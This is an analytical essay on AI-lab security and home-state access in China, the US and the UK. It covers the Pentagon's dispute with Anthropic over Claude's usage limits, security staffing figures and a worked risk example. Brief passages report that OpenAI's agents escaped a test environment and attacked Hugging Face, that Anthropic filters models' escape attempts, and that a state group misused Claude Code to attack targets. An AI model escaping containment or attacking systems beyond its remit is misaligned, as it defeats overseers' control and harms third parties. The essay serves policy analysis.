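### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The other dispute began over how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The Pentagon started using Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic says this use began in March 2025, under a special usage policy for government.

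In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon rejected those two restrictions. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to remove them.

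Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth chose another penalty, publicly directing the Pentagon on 27 February to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic received the formal notices on 4 March. Officials normally use this label for suppliers that might help an adversary spy on or sabotage military systems. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude and barred its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. It also required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argued that this requirement was hard to reconcile with calling the company a danger.

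Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. According to its brief (Anthropic, 2026), it challenged a designation under section 3252 of the defence code in California and another under section 4713 of the procurement code in the federal appeals court in Washington.

The California court blocked the section 3252 designation on 26 March while the case continued. Government lawyers had described a much narrower ban to the court than Hegseth's public statements suggested. They said it wouldn't stop military contractors from using Claude for other customers, or as a general tool for writing software for the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

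In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech, and struck down that designation. She found that the Pentagon had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. She saw no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

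Anthropic did worse in the Washington appeals court, which refused in April to suspend the section 4713 designation. The court considered financial harm to one company less serious than having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorised and necessary. The judges didn't doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" isn't the kind of risk the law covers.

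Henderson's reading better fits the law's usual concern with spying and sabotage. A military buyer needs to know that software will work when ordered, but it can choose another supplier to get that assurance. Anthropic warns that the majority's reading could apply to every government contractor. Many suppliers restrict how customers use their products, though few of those restrictions would worry the Pentagon as much as Anthropic's.

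On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full appeals court. It argued that the Pentagon had skipped the law's protections, which normally include notice and a chance to respond, and that the majority had wrongly treated the omissions as harmless. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

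Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November. Under the current ruling, the Pentagon can for now keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but the rest of the government can still buy it.

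The Pentagon demanded control over how it could use Anthropic's product, and the court record doesn't describe a demand for the company's weights or its other customers' data. Anthropic submitted evidence that by refusing it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, far more than the maximum Chinese fine for withholding data. It was also able to refuse in public and keep its two restrictions, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it.

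### Five points of comparison

| Point | China | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | A general duty to assist intelligence work, plus powers over data and technical support | Separate intelligence powers with defined targets or records, plus broad trade and procurement powers | Broad powers over communications providers |
| Prior approval | "Strict" official approval for data requests, none stated for general assistance | A judge for most message contents, officials alone for some records and for export orders | A minister and a judicial commissioner for notices |
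| Refusing or suing | Complaints to the authorities, and lawsuits over some counter-espionage measures | Lawsuits, though some are secret and judges often defer on national security | Review by a minister, and a specialist tribunal |
| Public reporting | No statistics required by the intelligence or data laws | Yearly government statistics, and company counts in wide bands | A yearly report by the oversight commissioner, but secret notices |
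| Staff movement | Approval to travel, exit bans and some held passports | No general exit approval for private AI staff | No general exit approval for private AI staff |

American officials have narrower powers than their Chinese counterparts to obtain a developer's most valuable secrets. A Chinese officer can argue that a weights file is "data" needed for national security, while an American official would have to justify demanding the same file under a law written for messages, customer records or evidence of crime. The difference is smaller when the government wants to control a model's distribution or terms of use, because export and procurement law give American officials wide discretion.

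How much the American and Chinese systems differ on prior approval depends on the user. American officials normally need a judge's order aimed at a specific American to obtain that person's chats. An analyst can target a foreigner abroad under rules the court has approved for the whole programme. For a German user, this is closer to the Chinese system, although American officials must still answer to an outside court for those rules.

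American companies have a clear advantage in being able to sue, but suing doesn't always help them quickly. Anthropic won in California within weeks, yet the Washington designation was still in force more than eight months after the notices arrived. In the export case, Anthropic got its models back by bargaining. A Chinese developer would probably respond to an unwelcome order the same way, except that Anthropic could describe and criticise the order on the day it arrived.

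Public figures make it easier to assess American surveillance overall than at a particular lab. OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests for user data. The law allows companies to report national security demands only in bands, such as 0 to 249, so readers may be unable to tell whether a company received none or 200. Even a band would be more informative than anything DeepSeek discloses about the requests it receives.

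China and the West differ most clearly in their controls on staff, whom the Chinese state both protects more and interferes with more. An American lab can ask an engineer not to take a laptop to Shanghai, but it can't make his personal travel subject to government approval. Employees with security clearances are a partial exception, because they have to report foreign travel. US export rules can restrict what technology staff share with foreigners. The June order stopped Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's newest models, but it didn't stop anyone from leaving the country.

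American vetting also creates a risk that the records it collects will be stolen. Chander recalls the suspected Chinese hack of the US Office of Personnel Management, which exposed the records of about 22 million people, many of them from background checks. If Washington vetted thousands of AI engineers, as some experts propose, their files would be an even better target than China's travel lists, because they could also contain embarrassing personal information.

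### Whether the systems differ in kind

The argument that the two systems are fundamentally different depends on who can stop an official. Judge Lin struck down a defence secretary's decision against a company the secretary had publicly attacked. In China, the party controls both the courts and the security services. The same narrowly written statute would therefore protect a developer less in China than in California, because nobody independent would enforce it.

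Chander argues that China pioneered digital walls and that other governments have copied them, now mainly to keep data from leaving. The United States forced Grindr's Chinese owner to sell the dating app, blocked a Chinese purchase of MoneyGram and passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owners to sell the app or have it banned. France requires some cloud providers to be immune from non-European law, partly to keep data away from American authorities. Chander sees the new export licences for AI systems as part of the same trend.

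Like the American ban on DeepSeek in civilian agencies, these measures treat a foreign state's legal power over a company as a danger in itself. Chander traces much of the anxiety to Snowden's disclosures in 2013. The US government publishes the number of Section 702 targets, so a French official worried about that law has better evidence that it is regularly used than an American official has about Chinese demands on DeepSeek.

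Chander also doubts that keeping data within national borders protects it from foreign governments, since they can still hack companies, send spies or buy data from brokers. A Chinese lab that stores all its files in Hangzhou is safe from an American warrant but still has to defend itself against hacking by the NSA.

His argument concerns how states treat foreign access, while the case for a difference in kind mostly concerns what a company can do at home. Both can be right, so his argument doesn't show that American and Chinese developers have the same protection from their own governments. The difference matters most for an American lab trying to keep its weights from officials, and least for a foreign user, whose chats are open to intelligence collection in both countries and who can lose access to an American model overnight, as the June order showed.

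## How state protection changes comparisons of security spending

Very few developers in either country publish what they spend on security. The available figures are headcounts, mostly from Anthropic.

### What developers disclose

Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The effort began in early April 2026, after its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

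So the 150 were people who helped for a few months. The number leaves out the researchers and the permanent security team, and it includes engineers who worked on reliability, much of which is unrelated to spying. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on the company's share-listing prospectus, gives a headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September. The engineers would be just under 3% of that total. Anthropic was probably smaller in April, which would make the share somewhat higher.

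The best clue to the size of Anthropic's permanent security team is a forecast in its May 2025 policy. The company expected its ASL-3 security standard, which it applied to its more dangerous models, to require "roughly 5-10% of employees" in security and security-adjacent work. That would be between 265 and 530 people at a company of 5,300, though "security-adjacent" could cover many jobs. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes fixed lists of controls for future levels of AI capability as "overly rigid".

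Even less information is available about spending. Anthropic's operating expenses were $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion for computing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). That leaves about $5.3 billion for everything else, including pay for everyone who works on security. This upper limit is too high to help estimate the security budget.

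OpenAI has described the effect of tighter security mainly as lost time. In July 2026 its AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then raised the security standards for the systems it uses to train and test models, which it says brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused one type of training for two weeks and still had its largest planned run of that type on hold. Researchers who wait two weeks for a secure cluster are still paid, but an accountant probably wouldn't count their pay as security spending.

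Anthropic may face a similar slowdown. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes prototype isolated environments in which the company runs its normal work to find out how much productivity it would lose. Slower research could be one of the biggest drawbacks of the isolated network that SL5 requires.

Some published figures don't measure security. The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), which appears to copy a news item from The Verge, gives a number that readers could easily mistake for a security headcount. The teams it lists try to stop models from doing harm, through work on things like guardrails, evaluations and the values that models learn in training. Most of them would have no part in preventing model theft.

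Figures for Chinese developers are harder to find. Zhipu and MiniMax have listed in Hong Kong and publish listing documents and annual reports, but company accounts usually group costs under broad headings such as research and administration, and a security engineer's salary could fall under either. Moonshot AI filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in early September 2026, according to a brief carried with The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, so its accounts were not yet public at that stage. DeepSeek isn't listed and has no public shareholders to report to.

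The Chinese government doesn't publish what the MSS spends on protecting AI companies. There is also no sound way to estimate it from the ministry's total resources, since even its number of employees is unknown.

### Why budgets mislead

Even if every developer published an audited security budget, comparing a Chinese lab's with an American lab's would still be misleading, for four reasons.

Some of the protection an AI developer receives doesn't appear in its security spending. When provincial officials screen an investor for DeepSeek, the cost isn't in the company's accounts. Western labs get free government help too. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that the two governments' testers "materially improved the security of our systems", and the governments paid those testers.

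Adding the state's spending to the lab's wouldn't make the total comparable with a Western lab's budget. One counterintelligence officer in Hangzhou may protect dozens of companies, and an analyst would have to divide her salary among them. Her salary is also a poor measure of her effect. She might save a lab's best training method in an afternoon by warning the lab that a foreign service has bribed one of its engineers, or she might spend a year on routine inspections and find nothing. Security engineers also probably cost much more in San Francisco than in Hangzhou, so the same budget would pay for a smaller team in San Francisco.

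Chinese intelligence services are a main threat to Western labs, while a Chinese lab deals with them as a government authority and has to worry about American intelligence services instead. Two labs with the same security budget could therefore be preparing for opponents of very different skill and persistence.

A large security budget may also not be designed to stop the most capable attackers. Anthropic's 2025 policy, which it expected to require 5-10% of its staff to work on security, aimed to protect against criminals, corporate spies, most employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It explicitly excluded state programmes that single out Anthropic, for instance by recruiting an insider. Hundreds of security staff could have met that standard and still been unprepared for a serious MSS operation. Anthropic may now be aiming for a higher standard, since it says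 its newer models are capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

Western labs also have to defend against their own models, a threat that has little to do with espionage. Anthropic now lists models "hacking out of Anthropic systems" among the risks it must defend against, and it has built a filter that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test environment. Some of this work, such as stopping computing clusters from sending data out by default, also hinders spies, but the filter would not stop a bribed engineer. A Chinese developer whose models are worse at hacking can spend less on containing them without making theft any easier.

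**State help may replace a lab's security spending or force more of it.** A lab that trusts officials to check its investors may not pay anyone else to do it, which lowers its budget but may leave it just as well protected. If the MSS makes the same lab a key unit, the lab must spend more on required equipment, whether or not that equipment suits the threats the lab faces. An outsider who finds that a Chinese lab spends little on security can't tell whether its managers are careless or have sensibly left some of the work to the state.

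The same could happen in the United States. Gekker and colleagues call for public investment in security measures that individual companies can't justify commercially. If the federal government paid for measures that American labs now buy themselves, their security budgets would shrink even as their security improved.

**Staff bear some of the burden.** A researcher who can't get permission to attend a conference abroad loses contacts and perhaps a job offer, and the reported rule on relatives may keep his daughter from going on a school trip. None of this appears in the lab's accounts. The company may later have to raise wages to keep people who resent the restrictions, but the accounts will show that money as ordinary pay. An American lab can't stop its engineers from travelling, so it has to spend more on monitoring and access controls to get similar protection from insiders. Comparisons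 of security spending therefore understate the full burden of Chinese security.

Budgets are still useful for narrower comparisons. A lab that doubles its security team in a year is probably taking security more seriously, and budgets are easier to compare between two labs in the same city, which pay similar wages, face similar attackers and get similar help from the state. But a sudden increase may mean that a lab had fallen behind, as Anthropic's security team thought in April.

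### An invented example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much state protection could matter. It assumes that each lab always faces exactly one attempt to steal its secrets, and that the lab's defences work independently of the state's.

Suppose a Western lab's own controls stop 60% of attacks, so 40% succeed. A Chinese lab's controls stop 30%, and the Chinese state stops 40% of the remaining 70%, so 42% succeed (0.70 × 0.60). In general, if a lab stops a share L of attacks and the state stops a share S of those the lab misses, the share that succeeds is (1 − L) × (1 − S).

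If there is also a 5% chance that the Chinese lab's secrets leak from a state body that holds them, the lab's risk rises by about 3 percentage points (0.05 × 0.58), because the leak matters only in the 58% of cases where the attack has failed. If the Western state stops 20% of the attacks that its own lab misses, the Western lab's risk falls from 40% to 32% (0.40 × 0.80).

| What the comparison includes | Western lab's risk | Chinese lab's risk |
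|---|---|---|
| Each lab's own controls | 40% | 70% |
| The same, plus Chinese state protection | 40% | 42% |
| The same, plus a custody leak in China | 40% | 45% |
| The same, plus Western state protection | 32% | 45% |

The Chinese lab looks far worse in a comparison of only the labs' own controls. Counting the Chinese state's protection almost closes the gap, and also counting the Western state's help reopens it. An analyst who counts state help on only one side can therefore find near parity or a clear Western lead, depending on which side they choose.

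The ranking depends most on how many attacks the Chinese state stops. If it stopped none of the attacks that the lab missed, the Chinese lab's risk would be about 72%, including the leak. If it stopped 80%, the risk would be about 18%. The Chinese lab's risk would equal the unaided Western lab's if the state stopped about 47%, and the aided Western lab's if it stopped about 59%. Nobody outside the Chinese government has good evidence on whether the true figure is nearer 20% or 60%, and the ranking reverses within that range.

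The result depends almost as much on the Western lab's own controls. Without state help, the Western lab would lose its lead if those controls stopped 55% of attacks instead of 60%. A lab can narrow down that percentage by hiring people to try to break in, but there is no similar test for a state security bureau.

The custody leak matters much less here. Doubling it to 10% would raise the Chinese lab's risk from 45% to 48%, which could decide the ranking only if the two labs' risks were already close. The example also favors the Western lab because it assumes nothing leaks from Western agencies. The same 5% leak there would raise that lab's risk from 32% to about 35%.

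### What the example leaves out

The 42% figure in the example depends on the assumption that the Chinese lab and the state stop attacks independently. If the lab could stop 30% of attacks by itself and the state could stop 40%, the share that succeeds could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. It is 60% if the lab stops only attacks that the state would also have stopped, and 30% if the two never stop the same attack.

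In practice, a lab's defences and the state's probably overlap somewhat, since either can easily notice a clumsy intrusion. They may overlap less against insiders. A lab can see which files an engineer opens, while a counterintelligence service may learn that he has been meeting a foreign intelligence officer. State help is most useful when it covers what the lab can't observe, and it may add little if inspectors only repeat the lab's own checks.

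The example also assumes one attempt per lab. If foreign services made three independent attempts on the Western lab, each with a 32% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 69% of the time. The Western lab would then be more likely to lose its secrets than a Chinese lab facing a single attempt with a 45% chance, despite being better defended against each attempt. The number of attempts on either country's labs is secret.

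By contrast, leaving out deterrence probably understates what both governments contribute. A long prison sentence or an exit ban may persuade an engineer never to attempt an attack, and the calculation excludes attacks that nobody attempts. It may understate China's contribution more, because Chinese officials can also stop people from leaving the country.

### Who counts home-state access as a breach

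In the example, a copy of the model held by Chinese officials does harm only if it leaks. Many people would regard the copying itself as a breach. If the 5% leak risk came from a 25% chance that officials take a copy and a one-in-five chance that the copy then leaks, people who count copying as a breach would put the Chinese lab's risk at about 57% instead of 45%, even though its defences are the same.

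| Who asks | Main concern | Does home-state access count as a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's owners | The value of unreleased models and methods | Yes, if officials take them without consent or pass them to a competitor; probably not if the state pays under a fair contract |
| The developer's government | Theft by foreign states | No, if officials acted lawfully, but a later leak from their custody does |
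| The developer's users | Who reads their conversations | Usually yes for conversations, especially if the users are foreign; perhaps not for weights |
| Outsiders worried about misuse | Who can use a dangerous model, and for what | It depends on what the state would do with the model and how well it would guard its copy |

Owners may disagree about a ministry's use of the model. A state-backed investor could welcome it because it may lead to more contracts, while a founder who hopes to sell the model abroad could lose customers if they found out about it.

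Users have no agreed international standard to appeal to. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 American and Chinese government and company documents on AI. It finds at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, where it rates the overlap weak. A foreign user may well consider any government's lawful request for her chats a breach.

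Outsiders who worry about misuse can disagree about how much it matters that the MSS has access to a model. Those who fear that the MSS would use a strong model for hacking might consider its access worse than theft by a criminal gang, while those who mainly fear terrorists would care little about the ministry's copy unless it leaked. The ministry's copy makes no difference if the developer has already published the model.

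People can also misuse a model without stealing its weights. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that manipulated the company's programming tool, Claude Code, in an attempt to break into about 30 targets around the world. Anthropic detected this in September 2025, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. For someone worried about hacking, this may be a more serious failure than the loss of a training method, but a score for resistance to theft would leave it out.

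A single security score would have to be based on one of these definitions, so readers with other concerns would unknowingly get the wrong answer.

### A reporting template

A fairer comparison would report lab-funded security, state-supplied protection, home-state access and custody risk separately, so that readers could decide which matter to them. An owner worried about foreign theft might look mainly at the first two, while a foreign user would look first at home-state access.

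Each entry also needs a confidence grade, which rates the evidence rather than the security. A high grade means outsiders can check the entry against a public document or an independent test. A medium grade means the entry rests on a specific statement by a named organisation or on several consistent press reports. A low grade means the entry is an inference or rests on one anonymous source. An entry can also be "unknown".

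The table applies the template to Anthropic and DeepSeek, with the grades in brackets.

| Line | Anthropic | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Lab-funded security | About 150 engineers moved to security and related work for several months in 2026 (medium); permanent team and budget unknown | A database left open in January 2025 (high); current staff and budget unknown |
| State-supplied protection | Testing by American and British agencies (medium); effect on spying unknown | Travel approval for some staff (medium); screening of investors (low); effect on spying unknown |
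| Home-state access | Officials test unreleased models by agreement (medium); any transfer of weights unknown | Officials can legally demand data (high); the company shares user data with the state (low) |
| Custody risk | A government or contractor could lose its secrets (low); any actual loss unknown | The same risk (low); any actual loss unknown |

Several entries are unknown for both companies, and the table gives no total. Adding up the lines would require a common unit, and the viewpoints above show that people don't agree on one. The lines can also overlap. An inspection, for example, belongs under both state protection and home-state access.

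### The objection about guesswork

A critic could say that most of this can't be measured, so the template would encourage people to present guesses as findings. An American official could write "high" next to Chinese state access because of the National Intelligence Law, and a Chinese official could do the same for American surveillance. The critic would add that an auditor can at least check a budget, even if it is incomplete.

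Leaving out state protection is also a guess. An analyst who compares only security budgets effectively assumes that the state contributes nothing on either side, which is one of the least plausible assumptions for a country that screens investors and stops engineers from travelling. Readers can challenge an explicit estimate more easily than an unstated assumption of zero, even if the estimate has a low confidence grade.

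People who work on security already have to make such judgements, as RAND did for its upper levels. Anthropic has advertised for a manager of security risks who would oversee "risk quantification", including stress tests and scenario analysis. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. AI risk management still has "limited quantitative benchmarks", according to a foreword to the report, so the critic is right to distrust any precise number.

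Analysts can best avoid invented precision by showing their evidence. They should give a range or a description where they can't defend a number, and cite the document or report behind each grade. Two people could also grade the evidence separately, then compare their grades. Siddiqui and colleagues did something similar when two of them independently rated how far American and Chinese documents agreed, then discussed their differences until they reached a consensus. They didn't calculate a formal measure of the raters' agreement, which would have been useful to outsiders. For a subject as political as Chinese state access, the two raters should probably also come from different countries.

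Secrecy is a harder problem than guesswork because a full list of controls would help an attacker. Anthropic withholds parts of its roadmap partly for that reason. But a total headcount would reveal very little, and an outside reviewer could check the rest in private. Under its current policy, Anthropic intends to give outside reviewers its risk reports with few or no redactions, and to let them say publicly whether the redactions are reasonable. Such a reviewer could raise a grade from medium to high without publishing any controls.

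A Chinese developer could also hire a reviewer, but showing that person a request from the MSS might be illegal, and a reviewer who saw one might have to keep it secret. Outsiders could still learn more about the lab's own security from the review. The grades for home-state access and custody risk would probably stay low until a court file, a leak or a defector provided better evidence.
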